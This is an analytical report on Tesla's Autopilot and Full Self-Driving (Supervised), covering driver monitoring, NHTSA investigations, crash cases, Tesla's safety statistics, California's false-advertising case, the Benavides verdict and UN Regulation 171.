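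Tesla sets how long a driver can look away, and it has relaxed its monitoring over time. On New Year's Eve 2022, a Twitter user proposed letting beta drivers with more than 10,000 miles turn off the steering-wheel reminder. Musk agreed and promised an update in January, and The Intercept (2023) reported that NHTSA was looking into the exchange. A May 2025 update scaled back the camera's eye tracking, according to InsideEVs. That August, Tesla and its representatives said publicly that coming updates would "reduce the need for driver attention" and bring fewer "nags". Version 15 made the camera less strict in the faster driving profiles, which make the car drive more assertively. This seems backwards, since a driver has less time to correct an error at higher speed.

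Musk has also contradicted the written instructions. When asked in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using the system, he answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every US state, and Tesla's manuals still told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times. Drivers therefore faced different standards from the manual, the camera and Musk.

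### Drivers who appear to be asleep

In 2026, NBC News identified 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, cited the count in a letter to the Secretary of Transportation dated September 9. People had posted 17 of the videos that year, according to *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (Krishnamoorthi's office, 2026). NBC also found 13 cases in which drivers were fined for using the system dangerously, according to *43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом* (Darth Sahara, 2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT.

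The videos cannot show how common sleeping at the wheel is, because people film and post what is remarkable and nobody knows how many sleeping drivers went unfilmed. A video taken from the next lane also seldom shows whether the car was using Autopilot, Full Self-Driving or neither, and some of the drivers may have been acting. Still, the videos suggest that the monitoring can miss even closed eyes and a slumped head, which are among the clearest signs of inattention.

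Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had assessed the videos as a sign of a systemic problem, how well the camera works when its view of the driver is poor, and what findings would lead the agency to seek a recall. He wanted answers by September 30. Tesla, the Department of Transportation and NHTSA did not immediately respond to requests for comment, CNA reported.

He also objected to two messages that Tesla had reportedly begun showing to people who were driving by hand. One read, "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD." The other suggested the system to drivers who had drifted in their lane. A year earlier, Topka (2025), director of NHTSA's defects office, had warned Tesla that such a feature could promote the system to people unable to supervise it, encourage overreliance and imply that the car could drive safely without continuous monitoring. She asked how Tesla reconciled the feature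 with its own manuals.

The messages have some merit. A drowsy person who is steering by hand may leave the road within seconds of nodding off, whereas the software will keep the car in its lane. If she is going to keep driving anyway, she may well be safer with it on. But the message could also encourage her to keep driving when she might otherwise have pulled over, and using the software gives her less to do that would keep her awake. Krishnamoorthi sensibly distinguished an alert driver who drifts for a moment, and can still supervise, from a driver whom the car has just classed as drowsy.

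In *Article 39*, Tesla reports 67% fewer fatigue events on highways with the system on than in manual driving. But the recordings that the AAA Foundation summarized in 2020 showed more drowsiness when steering and speed were both automated, though those drivers used other systems. Tesla's figure may partly reflect how the company detects fatigue. It says its drowsiness warning responds to "fatigued driving patterns". If those patterns include weaving within the lane, the car will detect fewer of them when the software is steering, however tired the driver is.

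### Two investigations of how much warning drivers get

NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot found mainly that drivers were not watching. NHTSA has since opened two investigations into whether a driver who is watching gets enough information and time to step in.

One NHTSA investigation concerns glare, fog and dust. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, and it introduced a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and alert the driver. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of the system in October 2024. On March 18, 2026, it upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars equipped with Full Self-Driving. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either failed to detect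 the poor visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. In some, it had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Even an attentive driver may not notice that the system is impaired, because she can see the road but not what the cameras are picking up. Low sun that dazzles her too gives her a reason to slow down, but if it dazzles only the cameras, she may not know anything is wrong until the car fails to brake. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that it was up to them to intervene.

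The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on June 27, 2024, and began work on an update to the detection system the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency has since asked for the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labeling had kept it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with the system on. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting in some periods.

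The second investigation began in October 2025 and covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Most involved driving through a red light or moving into a lane of oncoming traffic. Six of the crashes happened after a Tesla entered an intersection against a red light. At least some of the cars in the red-light incidents had first stopped completely. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action.

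NHTSA wants to know whether unexpected maneuvers "forestall the driver's supervision", meaning that they end before the driver can respond. That probably depends on the maneuver. Suppose a car stopped at a red light pulls away gently, gaining about 4.5 mph every second. A driver who brakes hard after 1.5 seconds, the average response in the simulator study that the NTSB cited for the San Antonio crash, will stop it within about ten feet. If the driver has glanced at a phone because the car was stopped, and looks up four seconds after it starts moving, it will already be about 50 feet into the intersection. So an attentive driver can catch this error, but it happens when looking away seems harmless.

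A swerve into oncoming traffic leaves the driver much less time to respond. Two cars approaching each other at 40 mph close the distance between them by 117 feet every second, so if a driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond, the cars are 176 feet closer before she touches the wheel. Some drivers also complained that the car gave no warning of what it was about to do. Unlike someone driving by hand, a supervisor learns which way the car will turn only when it starts turning.

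### What "engaged" means after a crash

On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran off the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he said he had passed out while using Autopilot.

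NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary account, uses the car's data to confirm the driver's statement that Full Self-Driving (Supervised) was on. But before the crash he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator pedal all the way down, so he was controlling the speed, which was more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

The NTSB has not determined the probable cause or explained why the driver pressed the accelerator, so The Next Web's summary that the board blamed the driver and not the software goes too far. The driver may have mistaken the accelerator for the brake, lost consciousness with his foot on it, or meant to speed up. Each possibility would call for a different remedy.

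Under NHTSA's 30-second reporting rule, a crash like this one counts as a crash with the system on, even though a person was controlling the speed. The opposite mistake is also possible, because the system may be off at the moment of impact if the software steers toward danger and the driver takes over too late to avoid it. To establish the cause, investigators have to know whether the driver or the software was controlling each of the steering, brakes and accelerator in the last few seconds, and why.

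Some information about a crash in Fairfield, California, is not yet public. Just before midnight on October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove at freeway speed into four lanes of Interstate 80 that the California Highway Patrol had closed with flares and cones after an earlier fatal crash. It hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured the two officers inside. CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield* reports that the 22-year-old driver told investigators he had been asleep and that the car was in Full Self-Driving mode.

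That statement is still the main evidence for both points. Digital Trends noted that investigators had not independently confirmed that the system was active at impact, and that the highway patrol had not released the car's model or software version. According to Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on* (2026), the patrol also did not say whether the system had been on throughout. It is also unknown whether the cabin camera detected that the driver was asleep and, if so, how the car responded. Having hit a police car, the driver has an obvious motive to blame the software, though admitting he was asleep does little to help him. If the logs support his account, the crash will closely resemble the collisions at accident scenes that led NHTSA to investigate Autopilot in 2021.

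### Six million miles between major collisions

Tesla argues that the system makes driving much safer overall. Its October 2026 North American safety report gives the following figures for a 12-month period. The last two columns are calculated from these figures, assuming 13,500 miles of driving a year, roughly the US average.

| Type of driving | Miles per major collision | Years of ordinary driving | Times as far with the system on |
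|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on | 6,006,200 | 445 | – |
| Tesla driven manually with active safety features | 2,031,221 | 150 | 3.0 |
| Average US driver | 660,164 | 49 | 9.1 |

Tesla advertises Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as nine times safer than a human driver. But a Tesla driven manually, with automatic emergency braking and similar features on, already goes 3.1 times as far between major collisions as the average US car. Full Self-Driving therefore accounts for at most the remaining factor of three.

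In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal objected to an earlier version of Tesla's figures on several grounds (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They wrote that Tesla counts crashes in its own cars that set off an airbag, but compares them with federal data on a broader category, crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. Tesla also compares its fairly new cars with a much older national fleet, they wrote, and counts a crash against the system only if the system was active within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. They added that the figures depend on data that cars send automatically, which may never arrive if the crash destroys the transmitter.

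In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Philip Koopman (2025), an engineer who works on the safety of automated vehicles, thinks the proper comparison is between the same cars with the system on and off. When he applied it to the highway figures that Tesla published in November 2025, the advantage shrank to a factor of 1.8. He also suspects that drivers use the system on easier miles, and that its owners may be more careful and drive on better roads. He concludes that the figures are not useful for judging whether the system is safer or more dangerous, and that a fair test might find it more dangerous "or not".

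The factor of nine is close to worthless as a measure of the software, because it is affected by the age of the national fleet and by the mismatch between counting crashes by airbag deployment and counting them by towing. Neither problem affects the factor of three, because Tesla counts crashes the same way for both groups of its own cars. The five-second window does affect the factor of three, but it is probably not the main problem. To erase a threefold advantage, crashes between five and 30 seconds after the system switches off would have to be about twice as numerous as all those Tesla counts.

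The choice of roads is a more serious problem, because major collisions are rarer per mile on highways. In 2025, highways accounted for 63% of miles with the system on but only 46% of manual miles in Teslas with active safety features. Tesla compares the same types of road in *Article 39* and reports that major collisions were 69% less frequent with the system on on arterial roads, 50% less frequent on busier local roads and 40% less frequent on minor ones. On minor local roads, then, cars went 1.7 times as far between major collisions, well short of three times as far.

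Tesla acknowledges that even these comparisons do not control for traffic, weather, darkness or the difficulty of the driving, and it calls them associations rather than causal estimates. For example, when a driver takes over in heavy rain, the most dangerous miles of the trip count as manual driving.

Tesla's figures still make a real benefit plausible. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports that an earlier edition of the figures rested on 830 major collisions over about 4.4 billion miles. That many collisions puts the margin of random error at only about 7% either way, so chance does not explain the gap. Tesla counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, which Koopman considers good practice. It also found that automatic emergency braking activated 74% to 84% less often with the system on than in manual driving. However,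 the figures do not show how much of the advantage would remain if Tesla switched the system on and off at random on the same trips.

### What the figure says about the car alone

A driver was supposed to be supervising during all of those miles, so the six-million-mile figure reflects the car and driver together and leaves out collisions that the driver prevented. Tesla employees told Reuters about clips in which drivers took over at the last second because the software had not recognized pedestrians in a crosswalk, Carrier Management reported in May 2026.

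Estimating how safe the software would be by itself requires knowing what share of collisions its supervisors prevent, which nobody outside Tesla knows. If they prevent half, the software alone would go about 3 million miles between major collisions, which is better than a Tesla driven by hand. If they prevent 90%, it would go about 600,000 miles, slightly worse than the average US driver. If they prevent 99%, it would go 60,000 miles. The software alone would match a manually driven Tesla at 66% and the average driver at 89%.

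Tesla says that the driver's ability to take over contributes to its results, and argues that regulators should judge the software, monitoring, driver education and human supervision together. That is reasonable for deciding whether to allow the product as people use it now. But the results are not evidence that a driver can safely be less attentive, because they already include the benefit of drivers' current supervision.

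Tesla also offers evidence that drivers pay attention. Of 513 million lane changes with the system on, only 2.5% came within seven seconds after a warning from the driver monitoring system. This counts only inattention that the monitor detected and that lasted long enough to trigger a warning. The two BlueCruise crashes showed that a lack of warnings is weak evidence that the driver was watching. In another test, more than 90% of drivers made at least one relevant check, such as looking at a mirror, before the car changed lanes. But they were doing test drives for Tesla in its engineering cars in Europe, so they were probably more careful than commuters.

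### What one driver can learn from experience

Most owners will judge the system by their own experience with it. On March 25, 2026, Tesla published *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, about David Moss, an owner whose Model 3 drove more than 2,700 miles from California to South Carolina without his intervening. Tesla presents the trip, part of a streak of more than 12,000 miles with the system, as a demonstration of reliability.

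A perfect trip across the country demonstrates less than it seems to, because software that is far too dangerous to leave unsupervised would probably complete one. If major collisions happen at random, on average once every *M* miles, the chance of driving *m* miles without one is *e*^(−*m*/*M*). Software that would crash every 50,000 miles without supervision, about 13 times as often as the average US driver, would still complete a 2,700-mile trip without a major collision 95% of the time and a 12,000-mile streak 79% of the time.

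Five years of daily use is not much more informative. If Tesla's figure is right, a person who drives 13,500 miles a year with the system always on has a 99% chance of having no major collision in that time. If the true collision rate were ten times as high, she would still have an 89% chance, so a clean record is only weak evidence that Tesla's figure is right. To be 95% confident from her own experience that the software alone is at least as safe as the average driver, she would have to drive nearly two million miles without having a major collision or needing to prevent one, which would take her about 147 years.

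The smaller errors drivers see, such as a late lane change or a hesitation at a junction, could remind them to watch, but each improvement removes some of these reminders. Tesla says version 15 reduced the rate of critical interventions 25-fold, without defining a critical intervention or stating what it compared. Phil Duan, who leads work on self-driving at Tesla, wrote that the difference is hard to notice on any single drive and appears only over millions of miles. The remaining failures are also hard to notice on a single drive and appear only over millions of miles. Experience also goes out of date, since a driver who has learned where version 14 makes mistakes does not know whether version 15 makes them in the same places.

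If the 25-fold claim is accurate, the new version will probably do less harm even if people watch it less. Assuming the errors are no worse than before, drivers who used to miss 2% of the critical errors would have to miss half of them before the harm returned to its old level, though a driver who is asleep would miss all of them.

### When the car takes over from the driver

In November 2026, Tesla introduced Automatic Collision Evasion, a function that partly reverses the roles of driver and system. Tesla Mag, a French site for Tesla owners, describes it from the release notes for update 2026.44.1, which went out from November 17. The cabin camera tracks where the driver is looking while she drives by hand. If she does not seem attentive enough, for example because she has turned to reach for something on the back seat, the car can switch on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), try to reach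 safety and then continue driving. It can also do this when the driver may have switched the system off by accident. The function works only in cars with Tesla's newer computer, and only where the law allows Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

The first trigger could save lives, because a driver facing the back seat is not effectively controlling the car. The second could prevent some crashes like those that followed accidental overrides of Autopilot. Tesla has released no crash data on either trigger. The function can help only if the cabin camera correctly detects inattention.

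The same update added a counter that shows how far the car has gone without an intervention. Drivers who are unsure whether to intervene may wait a little longer to protect a long streak, although Tesla has published nothing on the counter's effect.

Unlike automatic emergency braking, Automatic Collision Evasion leaves a Level 2 system running. Tesla's rules require an attentive person to supervise that system from the first second, but the only person available is the one the car has just classified as inattentive.

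## California's case against Tesla's product names, and the Benavides verdict

Tesla's manuals told drivers to supervise the car, but the company sold the software under names suggesting that they wouldn't need to. Two legal cases concerned this mismatch. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, accused Tesla of misleading advertising and had to show only that the words were misleading. In Florida, a federal jury had to decide whether Tesla shared the blame for a death caused by a driver who admitted he was not looking at the road. The plaintiffs there had to show that a defect in the car or its warnings helped cause the crash.

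### What California objected to

The California DMV's *Accusation* (2022) challenges four things Tesla published, mainly on its website, on at least five dates between May 2021 and July 2022. Two were the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The third was a claim that Tesla had designed the system to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The fourth described a trip in which the owner gets in and says where to go, or says nothing and lets the car check her calendar. The car then drives her there on city streets and freeways, drops her at the entrance and parks itself. None of the cars Tesla was advertising could operate without a driver.

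The DMV served this accusation on July 28, 2022. In later press releases, it said it filed the accusations in November 2023, which may be the date of an amended version.

Tesla's main defense was that it had told customers the truth. A disclaimer on its website in June 2022 said that the features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous". The DMV had already argued in its accusation that the disclaimer contradicted the names and so did not cure the violation. Fine print can reasonably narrow a claim, such as a note that cold weather reduces a car's advertised range. But a note that a "Full Self-Driving" car does not drive itself contradicts the claim entirely, and buyers have to guess which statement to believe.

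Tesla also argued that "capability" referred to what the car might do in the future. That is a fair reading of the journey description, which Tesla wrote in the future tense, but the argument does not apply to "Autopilot", the name of a feature that people were already using. Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reports that an administrative judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2024, without ruling on its merits.

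A third defense was that the DMV had known about the names for years and had not objected. Some evidence supports this. In July 2019, three years before the accusation, the Center for Auto Safety (2019) and another consumer group wrote to the DMV that Tesla's statements led people to believe its cars had abilities they lacked. The delay might be a reason for a lighter penalty, but it does not affect what a buyer understood "Full Self-Driving" to mean.

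### The decision and the penalty

An administrative law judge heard the case from July 21 to 25, 2025. According to WardsAuto's *Tesla faces sales pause in California amid autonomous probe*, the DMV showed her examples from Tesla's website, emails and social media, along with user complaints. It argued that the average consumer reasonably takes "self-driving" to mean full autonomy.

In her proposed decision of November 20, the judge concluded that both names were misleading and violated state law. The disclaimer had been on Tesla's website during the period in question, so she evidently did not think it was enough to keep the names from being misleading.

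"Autopilot" is the harder of the two names to condemn. Pilots also have to monitor an aircraft's autopilot, so the name describes Level 2 quite well. But it conveys the need for monitoring only to people who know what pilots do while the autopilot is on, and most car buyers have never flown a plane.

The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days each. The California DMV adopted her findings but reduced the penalty (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, December 16, 2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

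The sixty days after the decision ended on February 14, 2026. On February 17, the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and would keep both licenses (California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026)). Tesla lost the case but never had to stop selling cars in California. In its accusation, the DMV had also sought restitution for anyone who had lost money, if the law allowed it, but the only penalties it announced were license suspensions. The remedy also did not cover people who had bought their cars under the old names.

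Some of those buyers are suing Tesla themselves. The complaint filed by CPM Legal accuses the company of years of deceptive marketing of features that cost thousands of dollars extra. In August 2025, a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed as a class action. Tushnet (2025), in *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*, quotes the judge's reasoning that because Tesla sells directly to customers rather than through independent dealers, almost everyone who spent thousands of dollars on a package had probably read Tesla's own description of it. A carmaker with dealers could argue that its customers had heard different things from different salespeople.

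### Do names change what drivers believe?

The DMV did not have to measure what anyone believed, and little research does. In the best-known survey, IIHS asked more than 2,000 drivers in 2019 about five Level 2 systems, giving them only the systems' names, not the brands. For Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Only 6% thought a nap would be acceptable with Autopilot on, about twice the figure for the others.

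This is evidence that people expect more from a system called Autopilot, but the name may not be the only reason. Autopilot was by far the most famous of the five systems, and many respondents had presumably seen news stories or videos about it. The survey cannot separate the effect of the name from that of Tesla's reputation.

An invented name avoids that problem. In a 2020 experiment with 90 people, the AAA Foundation introduced the same system under two made-up names, "AutonoDrive" and "DriveAssist". The AutonoDrive group was more likely to overestimate what the car could do. However, that group's training was mostly about the system's abilities, while the DriveAssist group's was mostly about its limits, so the experiment tested the combined effect of name and training.

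In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. If the same share of owners of the two million US cars in the 2023 recall believed this, that would be about 140,000 people. The survey had no comparison group with a different product name, so it measured how common the misunderstanding was but couldn't show whether the name caused it.

The names also don't explain some of what owners believe. In the 2022 IIHS survey of regular users, more Super Cruise owners than Autopilot owners were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, although "Super Cruise" is the more modest name. Hands-free driving and months of uneventful trips probably shape an owner's beliefs more than the name does. A name may matter most before the purchase, when the buyer has little other information.

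A German court considered a similar question before California did. In July 2020, a regional court in Munich barred Tesla from advertising with phrases such as "Autopilot inclusive" and "full potential for autonomous driving", in a case brought by an association that polices unfair competition. A higher court appears to have sided with Tesla on appeal, so the ruling only weakly supports California's position. Reasonable judges can apparently disagree about how an ordinary buyer understands these words, which is one reason to prefer a general rule such as China's limits on advertising terms.

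### The Key Largo crash

On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his 2019 Tesla Model S home on Card Sound Road, an almost unlit two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot was on, and because the road was not a highway, its cruise control would go no faster than 45 mph. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida sets out these facts in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

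McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-intersection with a stop sign and a flashing red light. He drove straight through and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

McGee agreed that he would have had a clear view of the intersection for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed. The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but did not sound an alert or brake. About 66 seconds before the crash, it had displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator. Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact, when the car was about 150 feet away.

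Tesla had plenty of evidence that McGee was a poor supervisor. In three months of ownership, he had ignored so many warnings that the car locked him out of Autopilot 23 times, about once every four days. Most drivers in the month-long Tesla trial were never locked out. McGee often got around a lockout by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. He had been locked out once on the trip that ended in the crash, and one more chime would have locked him out again.

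### What the driver expected

McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking, and police that he had run the stop sign. He later testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving. He knew it would not stop for signs or lights, and that watching for them was his job.

But he also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would keep him in his lane and avoid crashes. He expected the Tesla to stop if a parked car was in the way. These statements are consistent, because he understood his duty but was wrong about what would happen if he neglected it. A manual that only repeats the duty would not have corrected him, and he said he would probably still have expected the car to stop after reading the warnings.

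It is less clear where McGee got the idea. Electrek, a news site that covers electric cars, attributes it to Tesla's marketing, but the testimony only partly supports this. McGee said he had probably watched videos online or on Tesla's website, including one of people driving without their hands on the wheel. There was no evidence that he had seen the Tesla video which said the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons", and he did not think anything Elon Musk said had affected his decision to buy the car.

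### What the judge let the jury decide

In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom threw out the plaintiffs' claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation, Fortune (2025) reported. The jury would therefore not decide whether Tesla had misled McGee. Two claims remained: that Tesla had designed the car badly and that it had failed to warn drivers of the danger.

The marketing still mattered to the second claim. Under Florida law, a maker has no duty to warn of an obvious danger, and Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom replied that the jury had to consider instead whether relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was obviously dangerous. The test is what a reasonable person would think, so Tesla's name for the system and its public statements were relevant whether or not McGee had seen them. The facts before her also included NHTSA's criticism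 of the name.

This is a sensible way to treat advertising. Few people can say which sentence in which video gave them an idea. And a company that has told the public for years that its cars are safer than human drivers can hardly claim that the opposite is obvious. But there was little evidence about the name itself. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, called "Autopilot" confusing but admitted that she had no study or data to support this.

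### Does the maker answer for a driver who looks away?

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) called the crash "entirely the doing" of a reckless driver. McGee was speeding, with his foot on the accelerator and his eyes on the floor. Tesla argued that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that the law does not require carmakers to insure the public against bad drivers.

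Tesla's expert had tested 2019 models from Mercedes-Benz, Subaru and Volvo. In the tests most like the crash, each car approached the side of a black Tahoe at night at about 61 mph. Bloom excluded an easier set of daytime tests at 25 mph but admitted the others. The test cars had their driver-assistance systems switched off. Tesla considered this fair because McGee had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator, but the plaintiffs disputed that he had fully overridden it.

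The plaintiffs made three complaints about the design, and these tests are a good answer to only one of them, that the car should have braked for the Tahoe. The other two were that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and that it did too little to keep them attentive. Cadillac's Super Cruise already worked only on suitable roads, and the NTSB had asked Tesla to address both problems in 2017.

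Tesla had a better reply on causation. People were using phones at the wheel long before Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for the phone anyway, and that switching Autopilot off would not have stopped him from accelerating. A driver steering by hand has a strong reason not to search the floor at 62 mph, though some do.

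The lockouts are the strongest part of the plaintiffs' case because they don't require guessing what McGee would have done in a different car. Tesla recorded his misuse as it happened, so it could hardly call this kind of driving unforeseeable. Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' other expert, said Tesla should have disabled Autosteer for a week after three lockouts. Cummings thought the suspensions Tesla introduced with the 2023 recall would probably have kept McGee from using Autopilot that day.

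Bloom held that a crash can have several causes, and that each party who contributed substantially may be liable. The plaintiffs argued that a driver's carelessness relieves the manufacturer of liability only if it is extraordinary or bizarre. Looking for a dropped phone is ordinary, so it would not meet that standard.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, argues that Tesla could have reduced its liability by leaving Autopilot out of the Model S, because nobody would then have expected extra warnings or a driver-facing camera. The Chamber fears that this incentive will lead companies to hold back features that save lives.

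That would be a serious loss if Autopilot saves lives, which remains unproven. A maker worried about liability could also keep the feature and copy Cadillac's limits.

### The award and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, and 33% to Tesla. Hanson Bridgett, a law firm, reports the amount awarded to Benavides Leon's parents, and Tesla's motion states the amount awarded to Angulo.

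| Award | Total the jury set | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59.0 million | $19.5 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70.0 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200.0 million | $200.0 million |
| Total | $329.0 million | $242.6 million |

Punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, make up 82% of what Tesla owes. The remaining amount, about $43 million, is Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, because the jury found it one-third to blame.

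Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the injured people in this case were bystanders. In an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking, and the jury did not blame Tesla. Jurors may be more willing to conclude that a driver accepted the risk than that a bystander did.

In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, Insurance Journal reported. Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the case as pending there in the summer.

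The punitive damages are probably the part of the verdict most at risk. Florida allows them in product cases only for conduct as culpable as manslaughter. Before the trial, Bloom wrote that a jury could find "reckless disregard of human life" in how Tesla developed Autopilot. But in 2025, a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in a suit over the 2019 Delray Beach crash, because Autopilot met industry standards and Tesla had warned against misuse. Federal courts applying Florida law normally follow such decisions. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, adds that Tesla kept improving its warnings and that the jury blamed McGee most.

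Even if the punitive award is upheld, the court may reduce it. Florida caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, and the two sides disagree about which figure to triple. Bloom used the full $129 million, which puts the $200 million award within the cap. The Chamber uses Tesla's share of $42.6 million, which would lower the cap to $127.7 million and Tesla's total to about $170 million. The Chamber also argues that the Constitution may limit punitive damages to the amount of compensatory damages, which would lower Tesla's total to about $85 million.

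A reversal on punitive damages would leave in place the finding that Tesla was 33% at fault. If the appeals court rejected that finding, the case would no longer be a precedent for holding a carmaker liable when a driver fails to supervise.

### A 93-year-old driver

Tesla has continued to advertise its software in ways that are hard to reconcile with the need for supervision. In July 2026, it posted a video of Lois, a 93-year-old from San Diego, using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to run errands and visit her family. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) compares the video with Tesla's support page, where the company cautions that none of the features can replace an attentive driver. Musk has written that the software "enables safer mobility for senior citizens".

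California's complaint about "Full Self-Driving Capability" would not apply to this video, because the name now includes "Supervised". The video is still a problem because of who appears in it. Brian White, a lawyer who handles crash cases, told Osmonbekov that the older people who would gain most from a self-driving car are often the least able to supervise one. White has a professional interest in such lawsuits, but his point is a good one.

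Age affects some parts of supervising the software more than others. Osmonbekov cites a University of Iowa study in which drivers aged 75 to 84 were more often at fault than those aged 45 to 64 in right-turn crashes and in crashes at traffic signals. The researchers suggested that stiffness or poorer eyesight might explain the right-turn crashes, and that declining vision or slower reactions might explain the crashes at signals. The software could help with right turns because its cameras cover the directions in which an older driver struggles to turn her head. Declining vision and slower reactions at signals are a bigger problem for a supervisor, who has to step in if the software runs a red light.

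## UN Regulation 171 and the Dutch approval of Tesla's system

NHTSA obtained a recall of Autopilot eight years after Tesla released it. The delay was partly because US carmakers certify their own cars, and the regulator checks them after they go on sale. In the European Union, a national authority must examine a design and grant a type approval before the maker can sell cars of that design. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, issues about 50,000 such approvals a year for whole vehicles and components.

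Since September 2024, Level 2 systems have had their own regulation, UN Regulation 171. It covers how a car must monitor its driver, which the NTSB has so far failed to get NHTSA to regulate. In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, became the first European authority to approve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). EU governments may vote on December 15 on whether to allow it throughout the EU.

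### What a maker must show about supervision

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024) comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules many countries share. It begins with complacency, warning that the better the system is, the more likely the driver is to trust it and the less she will supervise it over time. It therefore requires the manufacturer to take effective measures against reasonably foreseeable misuse. In the United States, the NTSB spent years trying to persuade Tesla to accept that duty.

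The car must monitor the driver's hands and eyes, and treat her as disengaged if she takes her hands off the wheel or looks away from the areas that matter for driving. The manufacturer defines those areas but must not include the dashboard or instrument panel. If the car can't monitor her, the system must not switch on.

The regulation sets a deadline for each warning. The cumulative limits below are for a driver who looks away while travelling faster than 10 km/h (6 mph) and ignores every alert.

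| Time since she looked away | What the car must have done by then | Distance covered at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Asked her to look at the road, normally with a sound or vibration as well as a visual message | 510 feet |
| 8 seconds | Made the request more intense | 820 feet |
| 13 seconds | Told her to take control immediately | 1,330 feet |
| 18 seconds | Begun to stop by itself | 1,850 feet |

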